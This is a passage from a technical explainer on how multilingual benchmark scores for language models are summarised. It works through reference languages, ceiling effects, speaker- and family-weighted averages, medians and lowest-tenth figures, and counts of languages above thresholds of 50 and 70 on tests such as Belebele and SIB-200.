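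English doesn't always get the highest score on larger tests either. On MMLU-ProX, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 81.3 in French and 79.5 in English. With 11,759 questions per language, the margin of error for that difference is at most about 1 point. GPT-4o scored 59.9 in English and 70.6 in Serbian, a difference odd enough to suggest a problem with how the model replied or how the evaluators read its answers. GPT-4o's gap in Yoruba is 15.6 points when measured from English and 26.3 when measured from Serbian.

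English is still a useful reference because almost every study reports it, so readers can compare results across studies. When English scores unexpectedly low, evaluators should add a second reference, such as the average of a few well-resourced languages, chosen before seeing the scores. Measuring from whichever language scored highest would exaggerate the gaps, since the top score is usually partly luck.

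### Tests that are too easy or too hard

Easy questions can make a gap smaller. Suppose a test has 900 questions, and a model answers 600 easy ones correctly in both English and Swahili. On the 300 harder ones, it scores 80% in English and 50% in Swahili, a gap of 30 points. Its overall scores are 93.3% and 83.3%, so the gap on the full test is only 10 points. Adding more easy questions would shrink the gap further without any change in the model.

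This is a growing problem for older tests. Jev scores 97.2 in English on Belebele, which leaves little room for a higher score. As scores in other languages rise, the measured gap will narrow, even if a model's English is still improving in ways that a harder test would detect.

Xuan and colleagues built MMLU-ProX in an attempt to provide such a test. They started from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that requires more reasoning and has ten answer options instead of four. Claude 3.7 Sonnet translated the questions and revised its own translations, and two OpenAI models checked the results. Professional translators then rated a sample of 280 questions in each of 15 languages, but did not check the other translations.

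More answer options alone lower scores, because fewer guesses succeed. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports averages for several models on MMLU-ProX and on MMMLU, a translation of the original MMLU with four options. Mistral-3.2-24B scored 74.8 on MMMLU and 64.1 on MMLU-ProX. After chance correction the scores are 66.4 and 60.1, so fewer lucky guesses account for over a third of the drop. The comparison is rough because the two tests don't cover the same set of languages.

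Xuan and colleagues report gaps of up to 24.3 points on MMLU-ProX. This figure matches the difference between DeepSeek-R1's scores in French (81.3) and Yoruba (57.0), so it appears to be measured from French rather than English. The model's gap between English and Yoruba is 22.5 points. Their results also include a larger gap of 43.8 points, between Qwen3-235B's reasoning-mode scores in English (80.7) and in Wolof, a language of Senegal (36.9).

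A test can also be too hard to show a gap. Bajpai and colleagues ran 20 models on the short version of MMLU-ProX. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, averaged only 2.7 points lower in other languages than in English, while the 27-billion-parameter version averaged 6.4 points lower. The small model's gap is narrower because it gets so few questions right in English that its score can't drop much in other languages, not because the larger model is worse at them.

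The team proposes a different measure, the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score, to avoid this problem. For each question, it compares how often the model is right in English with how often it is right in the other languages, over ten attempts in each. It then fits a straight line through zero, and the score is the slope of that line as a percentage. A score of 77 means roughly that if the model always gets a question right in English, it gets it right 77% of the time in other languages. The larger Gemma model scored 77.2 and the smaller one 58.4, so the larger one is clearly better by this measure.

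Guessing can distort the HAT score too. A model that guessed at random among ten options in every language would have no gap, but its HAT score would be about 53 because it would guess correctly on different questions in each language. A low HAT score for a very weak model may therefore reflect guessing more than poor transfer between languages. The HAT score also needs ten runs per question and has wider margins than the transfer score.

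Newer models have nearly closed the gap on MMLU-ProX, as measured by the HAT score. The median score was 75 for a group of mostly older models and 93 for a group of newer ones, and the team calls the test "nearly solved" for this purpose. But a program chose the newer group by how well its members fitted a common line. That group contains only seven of the 12 newer models, and three of the seven are Gemini 3 Flash with different amounts of reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, the most recent model by training data, was placed with the older models. The team reports that the progress also appears when it divides the models strictly by date, but acknowledges that contamination could explain some of the improvement. An average over 28 languages can also hide a large gap in one of them.

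An adjusted measure can't make up for a test that is too easy. On the corrected version of MGSM, many models answer most English questions correctly every time, so there is almost no variation to fit a line to. The model rankings from two ways of fitting the line had a correlation of 0.97 on MMLU-ProX but only 0.65 on MGSM.

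## Averaging over languages

Every average over languages uses weights, even if nobody chose them. A weight is one language's share of the average, and the weights add up to 100%. The plain average gives every entry in the test's language list the same weight. Belebele has 122 language variants, so each one has a weight of 1/122, or about 0.8%.

Weighting each entry equally can still favour some languages. Belebele has seven Arabic variants, including Modern Standard Arabic in Latin letters, so Arabic accounts for 5.7% of the plain average and Zulu for 0.8%.

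It helps to think of an average as the accuracy to expect after a random draw. Different weights correspond to different ways of drawing.

| What gets equal weight | The average is the accuracy to expect in |
|---|---|
| Each language variant | A variant drawn from the test's list |
| Each language family | A language from a family drawn at random |
| Each speaker | The language of a person drawn at random |
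| Each resource level | A language from a level drawn at random |
| Each question | A question drawn from all languages pooled together |

A company that wants to know how well a model would serve its potential users needs speaker weights. Researchers who want to know whether a training method works for many kinds of language may prefer family weights, because models tend to perform similarly on related languages.

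### Weighting by speakers

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, propose a formula that covers equal weights, speaker weights and everything in between. It raises the number of speakers of each language, *n*, to a power τ (the Greek letter tau) between 0 and 1:

weight of a language = *n*^τ / (sum of *n*^τ over all languages)

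The overall result is the sum of each language's weight times its score. If τ is 1, a language with ten times as many speakers gets ten times the weight. If τ is 0, every language gets the same weight, because any positive number to the power 0 is 1. Values in between give more weight to languages with more speakers, but less than in proportion to the number of speakers.

The table applies the formula to two invented models and three invented languages.

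| Language | Speakers | Model A | Model B | Weight, τ = 0 | Weight, τ = 0.5 | Weight, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 400 million | 90 | 80 | 33.3% | 76.9% | 93.9% |
| Medium | 25 million | 70 | 78 | 33.3% | 19.2% | 5.9% |
| Small | 1 million | 40 | 75 | 33.3% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| **Average of model A** | | | | 66.7 | 84.2 | 88.7 |
| **Average of model B** | | | | 77.7 | 79.4 | 79.9 |

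For τ = 0.5, the calculation uses the square roots of the speaker numbers in millions, which are 20, 5 and 1 and add up to 26. Model A's average is then (20 × 90 + 5 × 70 + 1 × 40) / 26, or 84.2.

Model B leads by 11 points when every language has equal weight, but model A leads by almost 9 when every speaker does. The models tie at a τ of about 0.28. Both rankings are valid, but if a publication reports only one, its choice of weights determines which model appears better.

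The weights also affect which improvements seem worthwhile. Raising model A's score in the small language from 40 to 70 adds 10 points to its average with equal weights but only 0.07 with speaker weights. One extra point in the large language adds 0.94 with speaker weights.

Blasi and colleagues found the same effect when they asked where better technology would raise the worldwide result most. With speaker weights, the priorities were very large languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, although existing systems already handled these fairly well. Intermediate weights shifted the priorities to languages with many speakers but poor technology, such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba. Nearly equal weights shifted them to languages of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri.

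One worldwide average includes all of the world's roughly 6,500 languages and counts a language as zero if no test covers it. The tests it used for natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) covered at most 15 languages. If every language has equal weight, even perfect scores in all 15 would give a worldwide average of only about 0.2%.

Speaker weights have practical problems too. People who speak several languages are counted once for each language, and there is no obvious figure for how many people read Hindi in Latin letters. The formula also gives credit for guessing unless evaluators use chance-corrected accuracy.

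Even the score for one language is an average over its speakers. Blasi and colleagues compared question answering across spoken varieties of Swahili and found results about 10% lower for coastal speakers in Tanzania than for speakers in Kenya.

### Reweighting the SIB-200 results

In SIB-200's summary table, Adelani and colleagues report average scores of 48.7 for GPT-4 and 69.1 for XLM-R fine-tuned in English. These averages give equal weight to each of 21 language families. The two models were tested under different conditions, but their scores still show how weighting can affect an average.

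The 21 families contain 204 language variants. The summary table leaves out N'Ko. Multiplying each family's average by its number of variants, adding up the results and dividing by 204 gives an average that weights each variant equally.

| Family | Variants | GPT-4 | XLM-R | XLM-R's lead | Weight by family | Weight by variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indo-European | 79 | 66.6 | 82.4 | 15.8 | 4.8% | 38.7% |
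| Atlantic-Congo | 34 | 29.2 | 41.4 | 12.2 | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| Afro-Asiatic | 21 | 54.6 | 67.4 | 12.8 | 4.8% | 10.3% |
| Austronesian | 21 | 47.1 | 64.0 | 16.9 | 4.8% | 10.3% |
| Nine families with one variant each | 9 | 51.6 | 75.3 | 23.7 | 42.9% | 4.4% |
| **All 21, equal weight per family** | | 48.7 | 69.1 | 20.4 | | |
| **All 21, equal weight per variant** | | 52.6 | 68.7 | 16.1 | | |

(Eight families with between 2 and 11 variants are missing from the rows above but count in both averages.)

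Averaging by family instead of by variant raises GPT-4's average by 3.9 points and lowers XLM-R's by 0.4, so XLM-R's lead shrinks from 20.4 points to about 16. Most of the change comes from the nine families with a single variant, which carry 43% of the weight in the family average but 4% in the variant average. They include Basque, where XLM-R led by 36.1 points, and Aymara, where it led by 32.5.

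Family weights usefully stop the 79 Indo-European variants from dominating the result, but they give Basque 79 times the weight of Hindi. They also depend on how researchers draw up the list of families. One of the 21 families is a category for constructed languages that contains only Esperanto, so Esperanto counts as much as all the Indo-European languages together.

A family's score can also hide large differences within the family. GPT-4 averaged 54.6 across the 21 Afro-Asiatic variants, but 75.1 in the ten that are forms of Arabic and 35.8 in the other eleven, which include Hausa, Somali and Tigrinya.

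Weighting languages by their number of speakers would probably raise GPT-4's average well above 52.6, since it scored between 76 and 81 in four widely spoken languages: English, Chinese, Hindi and Spanish. Averages from two publications are therefore comparable only if both use the same weights. On SIB-200, averaging over language families instead of language variants changes one model's score by almost 4 points.

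### What a high average can hide

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the model an average of 94.0% over the 42 languages of Global MMLU, the translated exam questions. An average of 94.0 means that the 42 scores add up to 3,948. Many different sets of scores have that sum:

| Scores | Sum | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 42 languages at 94 | 3,948 | 94.0 | 94 |
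| 38 languages at 96, four at 75 | 3,948 | 94.0 | 75 |
| 41 languages at 95, one at 53 | 3,948 | 94.0 | 53 |

This is a point about arithmetic, not a finding about the model. Claude Fable 5.1 may well score close to 94 in every language, but the average isn't enough to confirm it.

The more languages a test covers, the less its plain average changes when the score in one language falls, because that drop is divided by the number of languages. With 42 languages, a model has to lose 42 points in one of them for the average to fall by one point. With Belebele's 122 variants, a fall from 97 to 0 in one variant would lower the average by only 0.8 points.

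Small improvements in an average are just as ambiguous. The previous version, Claude Fable 5, averaged 93.6 across the 42 languages, 0.4 points lower than the new one. Each language could have gained 0.4 points, or 41 could have gained one point each while the last one lost 24. Anthropic ran the test only once for each model, so some of the difference may also be chance.

### Averages by resource level

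One remedy is to publish a separate average for each resource level. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) does this for 101 languages. It uses MultiBLiMP, a test of sentence pairs that differ in one word form, such as "the points system acts as a guide" and "the points system act as a guide". A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing scores 50%.

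The languages are grouped by how many tokens of text each has in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The scores below are for base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.

| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B | Llama 3.1 8B | TinyAya 3.35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | 7 | 98.6 | 98.9 | 97.1 | 97.6 |
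| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 96.8 | 97.8 | 91.9 | 88.0 |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 86.6 | 88.2 | 82.9 | 74.1 |
| Up to 10 million | 36 | 66.7 | 68.6 | 65.0 | 62.1 |
| **All languages** | 101 | 84.2 | 85.6 | 80.9 | 76.7 |

Gemma 4 is almost perfect in the seven languages with the most text and not far above guessing in many of those with the least, a difference that its overall average of 85.6 does not show. All the models for which Chen and Jumelet published group averages, including the chatbot versions, scored between 61 and 69 in the lowest group.

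The groups also show where models differ. TinyAya, a small model designed to support many languages, scored slightly higher than Llama in the top group but almost 9 points lower in the third. The overall averages show a gap of about 4 points, but not which groups it came from.

Averages close to chance need particular care. When Gemma 3 became a chatbot, it lost 3.5 points in the top group and 5.0 in the lowest, which looks like a similar loss. But in the lowest group the model had far less to lose. As a share of accuracy above chance, the loss was 7.1% in the top group and 20.6% in the lowest. (That calculation leaves out 12 languages in which the base model was at or below chance.)

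Scores can still differ widely within a group. In the lowest group, Gemma 4 scored 96.9 in Middle French, 89.5 in Wolof, 66.2 in Gothic and 44.2 in Karo. Middle French probably benefits from its similarity to modern French, which has a huge amount of text. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average, was 22.4 points in this group and 0.7 in the top one. The average of 98.9 is therefore a good estimate for any of the seven best-resourced languages, but the average of 68.6 is far from the scores of most of the other 36.

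The lowest group also mixes languages that matter for different reasons. Nobody speaks Gothic or Hittite any more, whereas Wolof has millions of speakers. Weighting the average by number of speakers would remove Gothic and Hittite completely.

Since the test has very unequal numbers of sentence pairs, from 7 in Gujarati to 4,615 in Old Russian, the overall result depends heavily on the weights. Three averages of the same Gemma 4 answers look like this:

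- Equal weight per language gives 85.6, the figure that Chen and Jumelet use.
- Equal weight per resource level gives 88.4, because the seven best-resourced languages then make up a quarter of the result.
- Equal weight per sentence pair gives 92.7, because the lowest group has 36% of the languages but only 12% of the pairs.

Weighting each language equally is the best of the three methods for judging coverage, although the seven Gujarati pairs then count as much as thousands of pairs in other languages. Chen and Jumelet checked how much noise this adds and found that the largest models' overall averages had a standard error of at most 0.5 points, which gives a margin of error of about one point. That margin applies only to the overall average, and some individual languages have far too few pairs for a reliable score.

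### Median, lowest tenth and minimum

Evaluators can also report figures that describe the spread of scores. The median is the middle score when the languages are ranked by score. The lowest tenth is the average score of the weakest 10% of languages, though some publications use the term for the score that separates those languages from the rest. The minimum is the score in the weakest language.

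The four invented models below each have an average of 80 over 100 languages.

| Scores | Mean | Median | Lowest tenth | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 languages at 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 50 languages at 95, 50 at 65 | 80 | 80 | 65 | 65 |
| 90 languages at 85, ten at 35 | 80 | 85 | 35 | 35 |
| 99 languages at 80.5, one at 30.5 | 80 | 80.5 | 75.5 | 30.5 |

The median is the same for the first two models, and for the second it is far from every actual score. It describes the typical language well when most scores are close together, but it doesn't reflect how low the scores of the weak languages are. In the third row, the ten weak languages could drop from 35 to 0 without changing the median of 85.

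The third and fourth models have almost the same minimum, but the lowest tenth separates them because the third fails in a whole group of languages and the fourth does poorly in only one.

On SIB-200, a tenth of the 205 variants is about 20.

| SIB-200 | Mean | Median | Average of the weakest 20 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, fine-tuned in English | 68.8 | About 79 | 27.8 | 22.2 (Banjar in Arabic script) |
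| GPT-4, zero-shot | 52.6 | 60.0 | 6.6 | 0 (Santali) |

XLM-R's median is about 10 points above its mean because a long tail of low-scoring languages pulls the mean down. Fewer than 20 of the 205 language variants score within five points of the mean of 68.8. GPT-4's 20 lowest scores are all below chance, probably because many of its replies named no valid topic.

If GPT-4's score in Santali rose from 0 to 50, its mean would rise by 0.2 points and its median would not change. The average of its 20 weakest languages, the lowest tenth, would rise from 6.6 to 7.2. The minimum would rise only to 1.1, its score in Tamazight. Developers can better track progress in weak languages with the average of the lowest tenth, which responds to improvements in any of them and depends less on a single result than the minimum does.

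The minimum is the least stable of these figures. It tends to fall for the same model as a test adds languages, and one bad translation or one set of misread answers can determine it. On MultiBLiMP, Gemma 4's minimum is 0, in Tupinambá, an extinct language of Brazil for which the test has nine sentence pairs. The minimum is still worth publishing with the name of the language and the number of questions, because it helps readers decide where to look first.

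The standard deviation is less useful alongside the mean when scores are skewed. Gemma 4's mean score on MultiBLiMP is 85.6 with a standard deviation of 19.1, so one standard deviation above the mean is 104.7, which is higher than the maximum possible score. Most of its languages score close to 100 and a minority score far lower. The median and the lowest tenth describe this pattern better.

With fewer than about 50 languages, the average of the lowest tenth covers so few scores that evaluators may as well list the weakest languages by name. For the 42 languages of Global MMLU, it would be the average of the weakest four. If 41 languages score 95 and one scores 53, that average is 84.5 and the minimum is 53. If 38 score 96 and four score 75, both figures are 75. The mean over all languages is 94.0 in both cases, and publishing the other two figures beside it would distinguish them.

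## Counting the languages above 50 or 70

The share above a threshold is the percentage of languages in which a model reaches a fixed score. It suits readers who want to know how many languages a model can handle, which they can't learn from an average.

When Bandarkar and colleagues released Belebele in 2023, they published beside every average the share of languages in which the model scored above 50 and the share above 70. They give no reason for either threshold, so both are best treated as conventions. They use a third threshold, 35, once, and explain it as ten points above random guessing. Llama-2-chat 70B scored above 35 in 59 languages.

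The count depends on whether it includes scores of exactly 70. The heading of the Belebele column is "≥ 70", but the caption describes scores above 70. XLM-R, fine-tuned in English, scored above 70 in 19 of the 122 language variants, which matches the published share of 15.6%. It scored exactly 70.0 in Hungarian and Italian, and including them would raise the count to 21 and the share to 17.2%.

Counting also requires a rule for missing results. GPT-3.5 Turbo returned errors on the characters of Shan and Odia, so it has scores for only 120 of the 122 variants. The Belebele paper reports the share of variants on which the model scored above 50 as 44.2% in one table and 43.4% in another. These figures match 53 of 120 and 53 of 122, respectively.

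The more variants a report excludes, the more the share can change. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) covers 80 of Belebele's 122 variants and leaves out the other 42, which it calls "unoptimized". If a model scored above 70 in 72 of those 80, its share would be 90%. Over all 122 variants, its share could range from 59%, if it scored above 70 in none of the other 42, to 93%, if it did so in all of them.

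### What 50 and 70 mean on different tests

A score of 50 is twice the chance level on Belebele, but only chance level on a test with two options. Correcting for chance shows where each threshold falls between guessing and a perfect score.

| Options | Example | Chance level | Position of 50 | Position of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | *Global PIQA*, native part | 50% | 0% | 40% |
| 4 | Belebele | 25% | 33% | 60% |
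| 7 | SIB-200 | 14% | 42% | 65% |
| 10 | MMLU-ProX | 10% | 44% | 67% |

A model that guessed on every question would score 50 or more in about half of the languages in native *Global PIQA*, but in none of the languages in Belebele. The shares of languages that reach the same threshold are therefore not comparable between tests with different numbers of answer options.

### How two models can swap places

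Llama 2 70B and XLM-R each win at one of Belebele's two thresholds.

| | English | Average | Above 50 | Above 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, prompted | 90.9 | 48.0 | 38.5% (47 variants) | 26.2% (32) |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned in English | 76.2 | 54.0 | 64.8% (79) | 15.6% (19) |

The main reason is that 70 is close to the best XLM-R can do. It scores 76.2 in English, so it falls below 70 in any language where its score is more than 6.2 points lower than that. Llama 2's score can drop 20.9 points from its English level before it falls below 70. After correcting for chance, a score of 70 is 68% of Llama 2's English score and 88% of XLM-R's.

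The models' scores are also distributed differently. Llama 2 does very well in about a quarter of the variants and scores below 40 in half of them. XLM-R scores from 50 to 70 in 60 variants, while Llama 2 does so in only 15. A developer would have preferred Llama 2 for high accuracy in a few dozen well-resourced languages and XLM-R for moderate accuracy in many languages.

The result also depends on the exact threshold. At 67 instead of 70, XLM-R would have led by 36 variants to 33, and there is no inherent reason to prefer 70.

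These two models were also tested in different settings, but the same reversal occurs between models tested in the same setting. After fine-tuning in English, XLM-V scored above 50 in 69.7% of variants and InfoXLM in 67.2%, but InfoXLM scored above 70 in 28.7% of variants and XLM-V in only about 21%. InfoXLM also has the higher English score, 79.3 against 76.2.

Counting the languages above a threshold can exaggerate or hide an improvement. When Bandarkar and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R on translated training data instead of English data, its average accuracy rose by 4.9 points, but the share of languages above 70 rose from 15.6% to 36.1% because many had been just below the threshold.

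Translating the test questions into English for Llama-2-chat 70B had the opposite effect. Across 91 languages, the average score rose by 13.0 points, and the share of languages scoring above 50 rose from 35.2% to 78.0%. But the share above 70 stayed at 2.2%. The model scores only 78.8 on the original English questions, and translation errors lower its scores further, so very few languages could reach 70.

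A threshold of 60 would have shown part of the gain, with the share rising from 25% to 47%. The Kannada score rose from 21.9 to 62.0.

The share of languages above 70 was 2.2%, or two languages, both with and without translation, but one of the two changed. French passed in both cases. With translation, simplified Chinese rose from 62.4 to 71.2 and replaced Portuguese, which slipped from 70.2 to 69.9.

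### The curve behind the summaries

The shares of languages above 50 and 70 are two points on a curve that gives the share above every threshold. The table shows more points on this curve for the same two models.

| Threshold | Llama 2 70B | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 83 variants (68%) | 115 (94%) |
| 40 | 60 (49%) | 88 (72%) |
| 50 | 47 (39%) | 79 (65%) |
| 60 | 36 (30%) | 54 (44%) |
| 70 | 32 (26%) | 19 (16%) |
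| 80 | 20 (16%) | 0 |
| 90 | 1 (1%) | 0 |

The average is the area under this curve. If S(*t*) is the share of languages scoring above *t*, written as a fraction from 0 to 1, then

average = ∫ S(*t*) d*t*, for *t* from 0 to 100

A language with a score of 60 counts towards S(*t*) at every threshold below 60 and at none above. With 122 variants, it adds a strip 60 points wide and 1/122 high. The strip's area is 60/122, which is also what a score of 60 adds to the average. Adding up the strips for all the languages gives both the area and the average.

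The curves show which thresholds account for a difference in averages. XLM-R's curve is above Llama 2's until the threshold reaches about 67.5, which gives XLM-R an advantage of 8.7 points. Llama 2's curve is higher after that, which reduces the advantage by 2.7 points and leaves XLM-R's average 6 points ahead.

Two points on the curve say little about the average. Llama 2 has 75 variants that don't reach 50, 15 from 50 to 70 and 32 above 70. Its average is lowest if every score lies at the bottom of its band, taking 25 as the floor because guessing yields about that much:

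(75 × 25 + 15 × 50 + 32 × 70) / 122 = 39.9

It is highest if every score lies at the top:

(75 × 50 + 15 × 70 + 32 × 100) / 122 = 65.6

So the two shares are compatible with any average from about 40 to 66. The same calculation for XLM-R gives 44 to 68. The ranges overlap so much that a reader with only the shares couldn't tell which model has the higher average. (The floor is approximate, since Llama 2 scored slightly below 25 in a few languages.)

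An average is even less informative about the shares. In the tests by Deußer and colleagues, Gemma-4-E4B averaged 68.4 on Belebele. If no language scored below 25, anywhere from 0 to 96% of the languages could have scored 70 or higher.

A few more points on the curve solve most of this problem. Both models score above 20 in every variant. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives areas of 47.9 for Llama 2 and 54.1 for XLM-R, each within 0.1 of the published average. Seven counts are enough to estimate the average closely and show how the scores are spread.

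### Languages close to a threshold

Belebele scores have a margin of error of 3.3 points at 50 and 3.0 at 70, so a language that scores 69 or 71 could really be on either side of 70. The effect on a count depends on how many languages score that close to the cutoff.

| | Variants above | Variants within the margin | Count if all scores are too high | Count if all scores are too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
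| Llama 2 70B at 50 | 47 | 10 | 39 | 49 |
| XLM-R at 50 | 79 | 8 | 74 | 82 |
| Llama 2 70B at 70 | 32 | 2 | 31 | 33 |
| XLM-R at 70 | 19 | 34 | 2 | 36 |

The last two columns show what the count would be if every score were wrong by the full margin in the same direction. For Llama 2 at 70, the count hardly changes. For XLM-R, the published 19 could be anything from 2 to 36, because more than a quarter of its scores lie within 3 points of 70.

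An expected count is a better summary than a count that treats 69.9 as a failure and 70.1 as a success. To calculate it, the evaluator finds the chance that each language's true accuracy is above the threshold:

1. Divide the margin of error by 1.96 to get the standard error. At a score of 70 on 900 questions, it is 1.53 points.
2. Subtract the threshold from the language's score and divide by the standard error. For XLM-R in Portuguese, this is (70.6 − 70) / 1.53, or 0.39.
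3. Look up the result in a table of the normal distribution, which gives a chance of 65% for Portuguese.
4. Add up the chances for all the languages.

Swedish, at 74.2, adds almost 1 to XLM-R's count, and Modern Standard Arabic, at 69.8, adds 0.45. The total is 19.7, close to the published 19, because the languages just below 70 roughly balance those just above it.

The range around the expected count depends on whether the errors in different languages are related. If they were independent, they would largely cancel out, and the 95% range for XLM-R would be about 15 to 24. But Belebele uses the same questions in every language, so if they are easy for XLM-R, many of its scores will be too high together. These shared errors make the range wider than 15 to 24. It should still be narrower than 2 to 36, since the errors are unlikely to match completely.

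The bootstrap can measure this range if each draw uses the same passages for every language and the program then counts the languages above 70. Drawing separate passages for each language would treat the errors as independent and make the range too narrow.

A count of languages above a threshold can be close to useless if the test is small. Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann (2025), in *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor*, describe a public leaderboard for up to 200 languages. To limit costs, their automated runs used ten questions per model, task and language, though they plan to use more. A model with a true accuracy of 60% has a 38% chance of getting seven or more out of ten right. If a model had that accuracy in each of 100 languages, about 38 of them would appear to have reached 70%. If the test had 900 questions per language, probably none of them would appear to have reached 70%.

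Publishing a confidence interval for every score lets readers judge scores close to a threshold. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a set of maths problems in several languages, gives a 95% Wilson interval beside each accuracy score for 48 models. A score of 97.0 on its original questions has an interval from 91.5 to 99.0, so the model's true accuracy could be above or below a threshold of 95.

### Other ways to set a threshold

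Publishing the whole curve removes the need to choose a threshold, but it often doesn't show which model is better. Llama 2's and XLM-R's curves cross, so to choose between them a reader still has to decide how much accuracy is enough. The curve also doesn't identify the languages, so two models with identical curves may fail in different ones.

Chance-corrected thresholds make the levels on different tests more comparable. The evaluator picks a position between guessing and a perfect score, *k*, and converts it into an accuracy using the chance level *c*:

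threshold = *c* + *k* × (100 − *c*)

The halfway point between chance and a perfect score is 75% with two answer options, 62.5% with four and 55% with ten. On Belebele, which has four options, XLM-R scores above the halfway point in 50 language variants and Llama 2 in 35.

This correction removes only the effect of guessing, so a test with harder questions will still give a lower share. It also doesn't correct for XLM-R's low ceiling, because on a single test it only relabels the thresholds. A position of 60% on Belebele is the same as a score of 70, where Llama 2 still leads.

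Setting the threshold relative to a model's own English score accounts for the ceiling. The evaluator counts the languages in which the model keeps, say, 80% of its English performance above chance. The threshold is then 25 + 0.8 × (90.9 − 25), or 77.7, for Llama 2 and 66.0 for XLM-R.

| English performance kept | Llama 2: threshold | Llama 2: variants above | XLM-R: threshold | XLM-R: variants above |
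|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58.0 | 36 | 50.6 | 79 |
| 80% | 77.7 | 26 | 66.0 | 37 |
| 90% | 84.3 | 7 | 71.1 | 11 |

The counts include English. XLM-R leads in all three rows, so the reversal disappears. Relative thresholds also narrowed the difference between GPT-4 and XLM-R on SIB-200.

A model can pass a relative threshold because it is weak in English. When the threshold is 80% of a model's English score, Llama 2 fails in Japanese with a score of 77.6, while XLM-R passes with 67.6. This would mislead anyone choosing a model for Japanese readers. Relative thresholds are suited to measuring how evenly a model performs across languages, but deciding whether it is good enough to use calls for a fixed threshold.

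A relative threshold also depends on one English score, which has its own margin of error. XLM-R's English score of 76.2 could be off by 2.8 points. That error alone would move the 90% threshold by 2.5 points, so the number of variants above it could be anywhere from 2 to 30.

The best of the three methods depends on the purpose. A fixed threshold works well when there is a reason for it, such as the minimum accuracy a product needs. Without such a reason, the counts at 30, 40, 50 and so on are more informative than any single share and take up only one line per model.

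### Where current models stand

For the strongest models on Belebele, thresholds of 50 and 70 now give similar counts. Jev, the commercial model that Deußer and colleagues tested in September 2026, scored 70 or more in 112 of the 122 variants (92%). At least one of the other ten, Nigerian Fulfulde, scored below 50 (37.4), so between 92% and 99% of variants scored 50 or more. The two counts therefore differ by at most nine variants. In 2023, they differed by 15 for Llama 2 and by 60 for XLM-R.

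A threshold of 90 now divides Jev's languages better, with 71 variants at or above it and 51 below. Chance could easily change this count, though. Jev's median is 91.1, so ten of the 71 variants must score between 90.0 and 91.1, well within the 2-point margin of error. The team has published every response from Jev and the two open-weight models, so readers can calculate full curves for all three.

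High shares can still hide large differences between models in individual languages. *XDecideBench* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) compared several models that, like Jev, choose from fixed answers and return a probability for each. It scored the probabilities instead of just counting right answers, on a scale where 0 is no better than giving every option the same probability and 1 is perfect. Microsoft's Decision-1 was the best of these models on Belebele in English, but in Burmese it scored 0.34 and Jev scored 0.81. These scores are not accuracies, so the thresholds of 50 and 70 don't apply to them.

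The problem extended beyond Burmese. For each of nine groups of tests, Šuppa and Kopčan took the model with the highest English score and checked how it did in the other languages. Another model beat it by a statistically significant margin in 56 of 232 combinations of test group and language. A ranking by English score is therefore a poor guide to which model will pass a threshold in a particular language.

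For somewhat older models, 70 still falls among the scores for African languages. Beyene and colleagues report Belebele averages by region for three models from 2024 and 2025:

| | Africa | Western, northern and southern Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.6 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 70.2 | 92.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77.0 | 87.2 |

Regional averages don't show how many languages passed. But unless GPT-4o scored almost the same in every African language, some of its scores must be above 70 and others below. In the team's results by language family, Gemini scored 58.0 for Nilotic. Luo, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, seems to be Belebele's only Nilotic language, so 58.0 is probably Gemini's score in Luo. Llama 2 scored 29.4 in Luo.

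Both thresholds remain useful for small models that people can run on their own computers. *Marco-MoE* (2026) gives Belebele scores by language for several of these. The table shows seven languages and four models.

| | Trinity Nano | Qwen3 1.7B | Marco Nano | Marco Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 76.9 | 81.4 | 81.9 | 87.1 |
| French | 66.9 | 76.3 | 79.3 | 84.2 |
| German | 64.8 | 73.1 | 80.3 | 83.9 |
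| Czech | 55.2 | 68.9 | 78.7 | 82.4 |
| Greek | 43.2 | 66.6 | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| Hebrew | 44.7 | 62.0 | 71.2 | 78.2 |
| Bengali | 38.0 | 52.7 | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| **Languages above 50** | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **Languages above 70** | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

Counting languages above 50 distinguishes only Trinity Nano from the other models, while counting those above 70 distinguishes all four from one another. Neither count would distinguish Marco Mini from a stronger model. Seven languages are also far too few for a general ranking, and all seven have much more text than most of the languages in which Llama 2 failed.

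In some languages, models of this size score below 50. *PashtoCorp* (2026), a project that collected Pashto text, tested small models on the Pashto questions without solved examples. Qwen3 scored 27.7 with 0.6 billion parameters, 33.4 with 1.7 billion and 37.9 with 4 billion, and Llama 3.2 scored 40.3 with 3 billion. All the models in *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) scored below 32 in Yoruba. Their Hindi scores ranged from 41 to 74, so Hindi could pass neither threshold, one or both, depending on the model.

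XLM-R, with 550 million parameters and fine-tuning on English questions, scored 51.0 in Pashto in 2023. All four newer models are larger, but none came within ten points of that score. The comparison somewhat favors XLM-R because the newer models had no such fine-tuning.

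## Reading what model developers publish

Most readers first see multilingual scores in the documents developers release with a new model. Each developer chooses the tests, the languages and how to summarize the results, so the amount of detail varies widely.

### An audit of 23 releases

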